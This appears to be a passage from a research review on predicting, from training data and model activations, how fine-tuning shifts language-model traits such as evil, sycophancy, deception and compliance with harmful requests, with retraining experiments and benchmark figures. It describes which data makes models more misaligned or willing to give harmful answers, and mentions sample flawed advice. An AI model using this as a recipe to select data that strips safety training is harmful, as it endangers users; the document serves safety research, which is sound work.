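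Even without triggers, some questions bring out misalignment much more than others. Zhang and colleagues measured a model's activations on each test question before any narrow fine-tuning, and used them to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variance across questions. Differences between questions make trait scores hard to compare across studies that use different ones, but they don't distort a ranking of datasets as long as every model answers the same questions.

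Studies also define bad behaviour differently. Su and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if it shows clear intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or explicitly unethical acts, which excludes answers that are merely wrong. Their models trained on incorrect advice were almost never misaligned by this definition. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, models trained on incorrect financial advice from the same original collection gave misaligned answers 18% of the time on average. The two studies also used different models, subjects and training recipes, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes to the gap.

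#### One rate, different behaviours

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* examines what a single misalignment rate leaves out. Its authors fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models. They tested each one for eight behaviours: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. The test contains 3,202 items, and they excluded items from the subject of the training data. They express each change as a fraction of the room that was left for the behaviour to get worse:

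Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if deception rises from 60% to 72% of answers, Δ is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30. The adjustment matters especially for deception because the original models already deceived in 46% to 70% of their answers on this test.

They compared these results with the usual headline rate, the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. The headline rate predicted the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the mean of the eight shifts across the fine-tuned models. It predicted which behaviours changed much less well. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical headline rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what the choice of test items would produce by chance. The headline rate explained 79% of the variance in hostility to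 humans, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception.

For example, models trained on one of Anthropic's mathematics datasets had a headline rate of zero, but their deception shift averaged 0.31. A forecaster that flagged this dataset as harmful would be wrong if judged by the headline rate but right if judged by the deception test.

Ranking the thirteen datasets by headline rate and by mean shift gives opposite orders for 21% of pairs (about 16 of 78). A forecaster that perfectly predicted the ranking by mean shift would therefore appear to get about a fifth of the pairs wrong if researchers judged it by the headline rate. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by comparing each trait direction with a score for the same trait. The problem is greater for studies that use an evil direction to predict a general misalignment rate.

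The same thirteen datasets also affected the eight models very differently. The mean shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.236 for Qwen3-8B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The authors suggest that Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted so little because of its unusual architecture, which let their fine-tuning method adjust the attention step in only 16 of 64 layers. A projection difference doesn't depend on which weights the developer trains, so it could be just as high for this model as for the others. Pooling several models in one correlation mixes these differences between models with the differences between datasets.

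Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that trait scores don't show. The share of coherent answers fell by about 27 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 23 for Ministral-3-14B. The authors exclude incoherent answers before calculating the rates, so the rates cover only the coherent answers, which may not be typical of the rest.

Random variation in the outcome limits how accurate any forecaster can appear. Some of it comes from the judge, which Su and colleagues reduce by averaging over all the scores from 0 to 100 that the judge might give, weighted by their probability, instead of using a single score. Training adds more variation, since the same data and recipe can produce somewhat different models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so its confidence intervals do not include this variation. If random differences between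 runs made up a fifth of the variance in trait scores, even a perfect forecaster would reach a correlation of only about 0.89.

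## Experiments that retrain on selected examples

Datasets that raise a trait by different amounts usually differ in many ways, so a correlation between their scores and the trait changes can't establish the cause. The dataset with the higher sycophancy score may also have longer answers, different subjects and a different source. Researchers can rule out many of these explanations by using the score to select training examples from a single pool.

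### The design

The researcher scores every example in the pool with the original model, then fine-tunes three copies of that model: one on the highest-scoring examples, one on the lowest-scoring examples and one on a random sample of the same size. If the score predicts the trait change, the trait should be strongest in the copy trained on high-scoring examples and weakest in the copy trained on low-scoring ones. The random sample provides a baseline, because training on any examples from this pool may change the trait.

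In another version, the researcher removes the highest-scoring examples and trains on everything else. This test is closer to what a developer would do with a suspicious dataset, and it is harder to pass because the remaining examples may still teach the trait.

In both versions, the model, training recipe and number of examples can stay the same, so a reliable difference between the trained models must come from the choice of examples. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) calls retraining the gold standard for evaluating methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data.

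A high score is hard to interpret without retraining. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) projected the training data of three open models onto a sycophancy direction. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun" and to describe named people, while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. Training on the cheerful data may well make a model more sycophantic, but the high scores could also reflect the cheerful tone. Yang and colleagues did not train models on the high-scoring data, and they acknowledge that their scores don't establish what causes sycophancy.

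Retraining can show whether the selected examples strengthen a trait, but not which of their features is responsible. If high-scoring examples are also longer, length might explain the result. Researchers can check this by selecting examples by length alone. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did so in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using data that causes emergent misalignment, and found that length predicted little.

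The same study illustrates why accuracy on labels is a poor substitute for retraining. Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, then ranked the examples with influence functions and with WildGuard, a text classifier that detects unsafe content. WildGuard separated bad advice from good almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for influence functions. Yet filtering by influence functions changed the retrained model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did. A method can be good at finding the most damaging examples even if it separates bad examples from good less accurately.

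### The middle of the ranking

A score can pass the test with high, random and low subsets and still be of little use for most of the data. Suppose it correctly identifies the top and bottom tenths of a pool but orders examples randomly within each tenth and within the middle 80%. The models trained on the three subsets would still rank in the right order. But the score would correctly order two examples drawn at random from the whole pool only 67% of the time, and two from the middle only 50% of the time. This matters to a developer deciding how much of a dataset to discard.

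To test the middle of the ranking as well as its ends, Paulo and colleagues sorted 5,900 examples of bad career advice by influence, cut the list into ten equal parts and trained a separate copy of OLMo 3 7B on each. The misalignment rate generally rose with influence across the whole range, though not at every step. It was about 20 percentage points higher after training on the most influential tenth than on a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower after training on the least influential tenth.

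So examples in the middle differ in their effects, and at least one kind of score can rank them by effect. But these scores came from the gradients of a model that had already become misaligned, so they were not forecasts. The result also doesn't establish that projections rank the middle examples equally well.

Other designs select examples at random instead of choosing those with extreme scores. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* trains models on many random subsets and checks whether the scores of the examples in each subset predict the outcome. *LoRIF* (2026) picks 50 examples at random before computing any scores, removes them one at a time and compares the measured effects with the predicted ones. Both designs need many training runs. Experiments with trait directions have mostly compared examples with extreme scores.

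### Selecting from real conversations

Anthropic ran the experiment on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations between people and language models. Its researchers used projection difference to select high-scoring and low-scoring samples for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and compared the models trained on them with models trained on random samples. Models trained on high-scoring samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random samples, and models trained on low-scoring samples typically showed less.

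The wording for the low-scoring samples may be weaker because some traits are already rare. If a model is hardly ever evil after training on random conversations, no selection of data can make it much less evil. Sycophancy can fall further, since ordinary assistants already show some of it.

The result held after Anthropic had a language model remove the samples that explicitly showed the trait. This suggests that projection difference does more than find openly evil or sycophantic responses, which a reader would have found as well. Among the remaining samples, some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored high for sycophancy. Answers to underspecified questions promoted hallucination, perhaps because answering such questions requires the model to make up the missing details.

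This is better evidence than the correlation across Anthropic's own datasets, because nobody designed these conversations to instil a trait. But it still comes from extreme examples, which lie further from the mean when they are selected from a larger pool. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1,000 examples out of a million lie on average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.9 for the top 1,000 out of 15,000. A clear effect in LMSYS-Chat-1M therefore doesn't guarantee a clear effect in the much smaller datasets that developers often use for fine-tuning.

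### Half-flawed datasets

Kowal and colleagues compared projections with gradient-based methods on four datasets in which half the examples were sound and half were flawed. The flawed examples were code with security holes, wrong answers to school mathematics problems, dangerous medical advice and extreme political opinions. For example, one piece of medical advice is to skip every third dose of insulin, and one political opinion cites an invented German plan to dominate Europe.

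They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture and ranked the examples with four methods: raw projection, projection difference, ordinary influence functions, and Concept Influence, the influence function from which they derive projection difference. They then retrained the models in two ways, dropping either the highest-scoring examples ("remove most") or the lowest-scoring ones ("remove least").

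| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples | Computed before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 57 | Yes |
| Projection difference | 142 | Yes |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | No |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | No |

The times for the gradient-based methods again leave out the preparatory calculation. Those methods also had an advantage in accuracy. Kowal and colleagues calculated their scores using the fine-tuned model's answers that showed the trait most strongly, so only the two projections were forecasts.

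For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The projections beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as in the medical advice and opinion datasets. In general, removing high-scoring examples made the retrained model less evil, and keeping only those examples made it more evil.

The most striking figures come from insecure code, where training on the whole mixture produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100 and training on a high-scoring subset produced around 10. More generally, training on the top 10% to 20% of a dataset could make a model considerably more evil than training on all of it. However, Kowal and colleagues report this for several of the methods, so it isn't specific to projections. The comparison also overstates the benefit of selection. Half of the full dataset was secure code, so a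 random sample of only the insecure examples might have raised the score too. To show that a method can tell the worst insecure code from the rest, researchers would have to compare the examples it selects with such a sample.

#### Flawed mathematics

Projections did worst on the flawed mathematics data. Raw projection sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples. Projection difference could work where raw projection failed, but it was less reliable than the gradient-based methods.

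Kowal and colleagues attribute this to how much school mathematics differs from the test questions, but that difference alone can't fully explain it. If every mathematics problem had a fifth of its full effect on ethical questions, the ranking would not change. The ranking would get worse only if the effect carried over more for some problems than for others, or if the scores were already too noisy.

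Noise from the prompts is a plausible cause. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so right and wrong answers may have similar projections onto the evil direction. Raw projection also varies with the prompt, and this variation could easily be larger than the gap between right and wrong answers. That would explain why projection difference performed better, as the theory predicts for varied prompts.

#### Sycophancy and Llama

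For sycophancy in Qwen, both projection difference and Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, including the mathematics dataset. Projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5, in which case subtracting the natural response should help.

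In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a trait direction, for both evil and sycophancy. Raw projection worked well, especially for sycophancy on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned, so that dataset barely tested whether a method could find the examples responsible.

The evidence that projections do worse than gradient-based methods on unfamiliar material therefore comes mainly from one trait in one model. The evidence for Concept Influence is more consistent, but the method takes about eight times as much compute as projection difference and, in this form, requires a model that has already learned the trait.

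### Keeping only the safest examples

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees that volunteers wrote and annotated. Between 2% and 3% of it is toxic. They trained Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part. The model's score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from about 0.5 to 2.3.

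They then ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to the evil trait and trained only on the safest ones. Raw projection gave the best result. With just 5% of the data, the model again scored 67 on MTBench, but its evil score was 0.8. Selection avoided more than 80% of the increase in the evil score without lowering the MTBench score.

However, the evil scores are all very low, so the whole effect is 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Some of it probably came from training on less data, because the evil score tended to rise with the amount of data. The fair comparison is therefore between the safest 5% and a random 5%.

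Raw projection did better here than projection difference, even though projection difference has the stronger theoretical justification. This may be due to the problem with base models that *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out. If the natural response is a poor point of comparison, subtracting it could add noise.

### Ordinary data and harmful requests

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a form of projection difference to find the examples responsible. After fine-tuning, Llama 3's activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they had moved towards compliance. The researchers therefore looked for data that would push a model in that direction.

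Their compliance direction is the mean activation over harmful answers to 100 harmful prompts minus the mean over refusals of the same prompts. To choose a layer, they calculated how well the two kinds of answer separate along the direction:

separation = variance between the groups / (variance between the groups + variance within the groups)

They used the layer with the highest separation measure, which was layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen. They also retrained models on examples selected with other layers, and report that the measure was a good guide to which layer worked best. Retraining checks the choice of layer more directly than steering does, because it tests the layer on the task of choosing training data.

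Their score also uses a shortcut. Instead of generating the natural response to each prompt, they approximate its activation with the activation at the last token of the prompt:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(last token of x)]

With this shortcut, scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one graphics processor, while two gradient-based methods took 3.5 and 6.5 hours.

#### The highest and lowest 1,000 examples

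Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested the score on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with two instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples and on random samples of 1,000. They then used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to count how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests. The table gives the percentages for one set of requests, DirectHarm4.

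| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Lowest 1,000 | Random 1,000 | Highest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75 | 1.50 | 36.75 | 63.75 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75 | 2.00 | 37.00 | 91.00 |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00 | 0.75 | 26.25 | 47.00 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00 | 3.25 | 21.50 | 84.75 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50 | 0.00 | 26.25 | 45.50 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50 | 10.20 | 26.75 | 83.50 |

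The order is right in every row, and the gaps are large. The same order appeared on two other sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and HEx-PHI, so it held in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and test. In 16 of them, training on the lowest-scoring examples left the model safer than before fine-tuning. These are the clearest retraining results for any version of projection difference, although compliance with harmful requests is a narrower tendency than a character trait such as evil.

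It is less clear what the score detects. The high-scoring examples in Dolly had much longer answers and more often involved brainstorming or open questions, such as requests for views on parenting or for ways to fake an illness to skip school. The low-scoring examples were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a given text, along with simple questions such as whether cats have wings. A developer might have achieved part of the effect by choosing long, open-ended answers. A model trained on very short answers might also give fewer harmful ones just because it writes less. Comparisons with random samples matched for length and type of task would test both possibilities.

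#### Comparison with other methods

As a text-based baseline, the researchers used Llama Guard 3 to estimate how likely each training example was to be unsafe, then ranked the examples by that probability. Training on the top-ranked examples sometimes increased harmful answers nearly as much as training on those selected by the projection. With Dolly, the 1,000 examples Llama Guard 3 ranked most unsafe raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm4 to 82.5%, compared with 91% for the projection. The gap was wider with Alpaca, at 43.75% compared with 63.75%.

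The classifier did much worse at the bottom of the ranking. The 1,000 Dolly examples it ranked safest raised Llama 3's rate to 66.75%, compared with 37% for random samples. In Llama 3.1, the examples ranked safest did more damage than those ranked most unsafe (55.25% versus 40.75%). This happened even though the same classifier also judged the outcome, which should have improved its results if anything.

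The method with the closest results was *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), or LARF, which also uses activations. It chooses a layer by strengthening and weakening each one by 10% and 20% and measuring how the number of refusals changes. It then ranks training examples by comparing their activations at that layer with those of safe and unsafe reference examples. LARF's highest-scoring examples did more damage than the projection's in 2 of the 18 combinations, both with Qwen and Alpaca (24.5% against 23.5% on HarmBench, and 25.5% against 23.5% on HEx-PHI). LARF's lowest-scoring examples were safer than the projection's in three combinations and equally safe in six. LARF was also faster, taking about ten minutes for 10,000 examples.

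Two quite different activation scores did well, so their success probably doesn't depend on the exact formula for projection difference. The comparisons with some other methods deserve less weight because the published figures appear to contain errors. For SEAL, a method that trains a separate model to rank the data, the rates for the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked examples are identical in 16 of the 18 combinations, which is very unlikely with two different sets of training examples.

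#### A correlation that is not about training

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also report correlations above 0.9 between their score and compliance. They averaged the score over collections of compliant answers and refusals, and correlated the averages with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant those same answers were. They did not train any models for this comparison, so unlike the correlation across datasets in Anthropic's experiment, it doesn't measure how well the score predicts behaviour after training.

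A high correlation was also easy to get, because the answers in this test for Alpaca and Dolly were stock phrases that either eagerly agreed to help or declined. A direction derived from the difference between complying and refusing should separate these easily. The result supports using the last prompt token as a shortcut, but the evidence about training comes from the 1,000-example experiments.

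### Removing the worst examples

Training on the worst examples can have a much larger effect than removing them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the 20% with the highest scores and trained on the rest. For Llama 3 trained on Alpaca, this prevented 86% of the increase in harmful answers on DirectHarm4. The rate of harmful answers was 12.75% before fine-tuning, 23.75% after training on all the examples and 14.25% after training on the remaining 80%.

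With Dolly, the rate for the same model was 79% without filtering and 60% with it. Filtering prevented only 29% of the increase, and the model still gave harmful answers almost five times as often as it had before fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 and Dolly, the rate fell from 80.5% to 47%, against 11% for the original model. Filtering with the projection nevertheless beat all the rival methods on DirectHarm4. (The figures for Qwen and Dolly are doubtful, because the row for unfiltered training is identical to the row for a different method on Llama 3.)

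Paulo and colleagues found a similar gap with influence functions. Training on the most influential 5% of the bad advice produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, compared with about 20% for the least influential 5%. But removing the most influential 20% of the career advice only reduced the rate from 45% to 40%. The remaining examples were still bad advice, and training on even a random 5% of the data made the model about as misaligned as training on all of it. The most influential examples also differ between models, so removal has to use a ranking made for the model being trained.

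Sometimes no small group of examples is responsible for a trait change. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour a chosen response over a rejected one. After DPO, the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user 32% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers compared the difference in activations between the two responses in each pair with the change that DPO had caused in the model's activations, and removed the pairs that matched this change best. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

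Their ranking used the trained model, so this was not a failed forecast. It shows that a removal experiment can fail even when the data as a whole causes the trait. Blank and colleagues found that training on 75,000 random pairs from the part of the data with the strongest effect produced the full level of sycophancy. When they trained on that part with the chosen and rejected responses swapped, the sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%.

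## Tests on published post-training data

Most experiments so far used data that researchers had built or selected to change a trait. Developers more often train on large general collections meant to make a model helpful, accurate and safe. Nobody knows in advance which traits such a collection will change, and some of its examples may strengthen a trait that others weaken.

Forecasts for this kind of data are easiest to test on models whose developers publish the training data, recipes and intermediate versions, because anyone can then compare a forecast from the data with what the model learned. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind the Olmo models, publishes all three. Most of the tests below use Olmo or its data.

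### Scoring preference pairs

Turning a text predictor into an assistant often takes SFT followed by DPO. A DPO example contains a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The trait score of such a pair is the difference between the two projections:

P = v · [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

If the chosen response projects to 3.0 on the sycophancy direction and the rejected one to 2.2, P is 0.8, and training on the pair should make the model slightly more sycophantic.

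This score follows from the DPO loss and the approximations behind projection difference. The loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before DPO, and β is a constant. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before the first step π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and σ is ½. The first step therefore moves the weights along

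(β/2) [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

This is an SFT step towards the chosen response minus an SFT step towards the rejected one. Projection difference approximates the push of an SFT step by the activation of the training response minus the activation of the natural response y′. Subtracting one push from the other removes the natural response:

[a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y′)] − [a(x, y⁻) − a(x, y′)] = a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)

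Scoring a preference dataset therefore takes little compute, because the model reads two responses per prompt without generating any. But the natural response cancels only near the start of training, and only as far as the approximation holds. The DPO loss also treats length differently from the score. It sums log-probabilities over all the tokens of a response, so long responses affect training more, while the score averages over tokens.

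### How Olmo's values changed

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tests this score and its SFT counterpart on many values at once. The researchers first measured how the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct changed over its training by comparing five versions of the model: the base model and the versions after each of two rounds of SFT (called Think and Instruct), after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning.

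Their test contains 43,960 user questions. Each question forces an implicit choice between two of the 265 values. For each question, Claude Opus 4 had written 14 sample answers, which range from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each of the two values. An LLM judge places the model's own answer on both scales, and the value with the higher position wins. The researchers then turn the wins into a score s for every value with a Bradley-Terry model, which works much like a chess rating:

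probability that value i beats value j = 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Only differences between the values' scores matter here, so a model that came to express every value more strongly by the same amount would show no change.

SFT and DPO changed the ranking most. Reinforcement learning changed it very little, perhaps because Olmo's version rewards only answers that a program can verify. Instruct SFT, whose data includes examples written to teach safe behaviour, raised values such as "age & developmental appropriateness". DPO then lowered these and raised others, such as "goal orientation" and "sexual freedom & pleasure". A developer would have wanted to know this in advance, since nobody designed the DPO data to make the model less safe.

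### Forecasting 265 values

For each value, the researchers computed a direction from the sample answers in the test. They projected the training data onto all 265 directions and averaged the projections over the dataset. They then compared the ranking of values by average projection with the ranking by actual change.

They compared three ways of representing a training example:

| Predictor | SFT example | DPO example |
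|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Negative gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the activations | Negative gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the activations |
| Activations | Dataset response minus natural response | Chosen response minus rejected response |
| Text embeddings | The same difference, computed by a separate OpenAI model that turns text into vectors | The same difference, computed by the OpenAI model |

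The text embeddings are an important control because they represent what a response is about and how it reads, but contain nothing specific to the model to be trained. If they forecast as well as activations do, the model's internals add nothing to the forecast. For the other two predictors, the researchers joined the representations from several layers into one long vector, so they did not have to choose one layer.

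They applied the predictors to Olmo's training stages and to a range of smaller fine-tunes. Some of the fine-tunes used broad data, such as real conversations from WildChat. Others used narrow data, including buggy code and the bad financial, medical and sports advice that causes emergent misalignment in Llama.

Most of the correlations were positive, and activations gave the most consistent results. They did better than text embeddings on DPO data but worse on SFT data. In an earlier, shorter account of the work, Sun and colleagues report a correlation of 0.741 for Olmo's DPO stage.

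The success of text embeddings on SFT data weakens the case for activations. When a dataset is broad and its values show in the wording, a model-independent summary of the text seems to be enough. The buggy code is the clearest case where such a summary falls short. Training on it lowered some of Olmo's safety-related values, although the prompts were ordinary programming requests. Activations predicted this moderately well, while text embeddings could not. The researchers conclude that a good forecast for narrow data should use what the model already associates with that data. This is plausible and fits the flawed mathematics in Anthropic's experiment, but buggy code is only one dataset.

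Since 1% of the data was enough for these forecasts, the values are probably spread throughout the datasets and not concentrated in a few examples.

### One factor or 265 forecasts?

The 265 values don't change independently, so a correlation over them is weaker evidence than it sounds. Many of the sample answers that most favour a value are refusals. For instance, an answer can show great respect for "intellectual property rights" by declining to help. The researchers gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable sample answers that are refusals. Among 12 leading models, the Claude models ranked high-refusal values high, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them low. Much of a model's value ranking may therefore reflect a single tendency, how readily it refuses.

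This tendency can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose the predicted and actual changes each correlate with the refusal scores at 0.86 but are otherwise unrelated. Their Pearson correlation will then be 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The forecaster could get this result by correctly predicting that refusals would fall, without any information about particular values. If it had predicted a rise instead, the correlation would have been −0.74.

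If the 265 values were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation outside −0.12 to 0.12. But if one factor drives them all, guessing its direction would produce a strongly positive correlation half the time. Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from a weaker tendency to refuse, and they think their method is probably detecting this single factor.

In the longer study, researchers tried to separate the two by writing a second set of test questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was willing to answer, with sample answers that contain no refusals. The changes in values still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. So the shared factor is broader than refusing, and the researchers describe it as a general safety tendency.

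The value directions have the same structure. Of the axes along which the 265 directions differ most, one separates safe values from less safe ones, and another separates emotion from logic. Forecasts that used only the main axes were sometimes slightly better than forecasts that used the full directions, so the finer detail may have added more noise than information. The three kinds of bad advice covered different subjects but pointed the same way along the main axes, and the models trained on them had similar value rankings.

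For some datasets, the predicted changes matched the actual ones better than the refusal scores did, which is some evidence that the forecasts contain more than one factor. The refusal scores also can't serve as a forecast on their own, because they are the same for every dataset and don't show whether refusals will rise or fall. A developer may care mostly about that direction. A method that only predicted that a preference dataset would make a model less safe would still be useful, even though it would not forecast 265 values.

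A sharper test would remove the shared factor from both rankings before correlating them. With r for the refusal scores, p for the predictions and c for the actual changes, the partial correlation is

(ρ_pc − ρ_pr ρ_cr) / √((1 − ρ_pr²)(1 − ρ_cr²))

In the example above, the partial correlation is zero. If the predictions correlated with the refusal scores at only 0.6, and the other two correlations stayed at 0.74 and 0.86, the partial correlation would be about 0.55, and the forecast would contain information about individual values.

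### Where the forecasts failed

One wrong prediction involved HH-Harmless, a preference dataset meant to teach harmlessness. The score predicted that Olmo would become safer, because the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, but Olmo became less safe. The researchers' explanation is that the chosen responses were still much less safe than what Olmo would have written.

If the rejected response projects to 0 on a safety direction, the chosen response to 2 and the natural response to 5, the chosen-minus-rejected score is +2, which predicts an increase in safety. But a model that learns to write like the chosen response moves from 5 to 2. The natural response cancels out of the calculation for the first DPO step, so that calculation can't explain the failure. Either the approximation was poor for these pairs or later training steps mattered. This gives developers a reason to check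 where the natural response lies before trusting a score for preference data that other models or people wrote.

The forecasts also failed for both of Olmo's own SFT stages, which are two of the main stages of a real training pipeline. The Think stage starts from a base model, whose natural responses are a poor point of comparison, and heavy training may have caused the same problem in the Instruct stage.

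The study also examined the size of the changes. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 16,000 of Olmo's DPO pairs and another on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Swapping changes the sign of P for every pair, so the two forecasts are equal in size and opposite in direction. However, the swapped pairs, which favour refusal, changed the model more than the original pairs did. The refusal scores described the changes from the swapped pairs well, but the changes from the original pairs were less predictable. It was evidently easier to make this model safer than to undo its existing safety training. A score that depends only on the two responses can't reflect that difference.

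The researchers also split some datasets in half by score. Training on only the safer half of WildChat made the model safer than training on all of it. Running DPO on only the less safe half of HH-Helpful, a companion to HH-Harmless, made the model less safe than running it on the whole dataset. In both cases, the change was larger because the opposing half had been removed, which supports using the mean over a dataset as the forecast. But when they trained on only the half that opposed the overall trend, the changes were smaller and harder to predict, so something about the quality or consistency of the data also matters.

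The method also failed to predict how misaligned the Llama models would become after training on bad advice. The researchers call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations are too simple.

### Datasets that each teach one value

Training on a general dataset changes many values at once, so it is hard to tell whether a forecast is right about any one of them. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, avoided this problem by training on one value at a time. They searched six published preference collections for pairs in which one response follows a given value clearly better than the other. They found 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They also generated SFT data for the same values.

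They trained four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families on each dataset, then tested every trained model on 66 values in situations where two values conflict. If a model acted on a value in a share a of the relevant situations before training and a′ afterwards, the spillover onto that value is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A spillover of 0.5 means training closed half the remaining gap. Each combination of model and training method has over 3,000 spillovers to predict.

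Liu and colleagues computed a direction for each value in the usual way and used the cosine between the directions of the trained value and the tested value as the forecast. They didn't score the training data itself. A dataset projection would reduce to this cosine if every dataset pushed the model exactly along the direction of the value being trained.

The best activation-based methods reached a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with the actual spillovers, compared with 0.05 for text embeddings of the values' descriptions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the activations came from sample responses and the embeddings from short descriptions. When Liu and colleagues embedded the sample responses instead, the text embeddings did substantially better, but still significantly worse than activations.

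A cosine is the same in both directions, but spillover may not be, since training on honesty might raise fairness more than training on fairness raises honesty. Liu and colleagues calculated that this symmetry alone limits the correlation such a forecast can reach to about 0.89. The correlation of 0.45 is about half that limit and accounts for only about 20% of the variance in the ranks. A common safety factor could also explain part of it. Still, the result covers many separately trained models and two training methods, so a single lucky guess about direction is a less likely explanation for it than for the 0.741 for Olmo's DPO stage.

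The same directions also indicated how firmly a model would hold to a set of values. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 random sets of six values and measured the average cosine between the directions in each set. They then inserted a reply that broke one of the values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models returned to their values more often when the directions in the set were more similar, with a correlation of 0.43. When similarity was measured from text descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12 and not significant. This fits the theoretical expectation that examples pushing the same way have a stronger effect than a mixture with the same mean score.

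### What an R² of 0.9 measures

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, claims in its announcement *Predictive Data Debugging* that it can predict which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken, with an R² of 0.9 "against what the model actually learns". This is the most impressive figure for published data. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim because it is building the method into Silico, a platform for people who train models.

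*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to name a trait beforehand. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as refusals or religious texts. The dictionary has about 65,000 features, of which around 128 are active on a typical token. Single features can be very narrow, so the researchers grouped those that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.

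They applied this to Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3. Dolci contains about 260,000 usable pairs. For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise. A cluster's score is the average over its features. For example, if four of a cluster's ten features count as +1, one as −1, and the rest as 0, its score is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. This is the earlier chosen-minus-rejected score with clusters of features in place of a trait direction.

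To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data and then on its DPO data. They had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO, and measured how much each cluster's activity differed between the two sets of answers. They then compared these differences with the differences between chosen and rejected responses, which gave the R² of 0.9 (a correlation of about 0.95).

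The figure shows that after DPO, the model's answers to Dolci prompts differ from its earlier answers in much the same way that Dolci's chosen responses differ from its rejected ones. This is a real forecast because the predictions need only the data and the model from before DPO, but the predicted change is also close to what DPO trains a model to do. The prompts come from the training collection, so the test doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, where emergent misalignment is hard to foresee. The test also uses the same kind of feature to measure both the prediction and the outcome, so a high R² doesn't establish that a judge or a user would notice the predicted changes.

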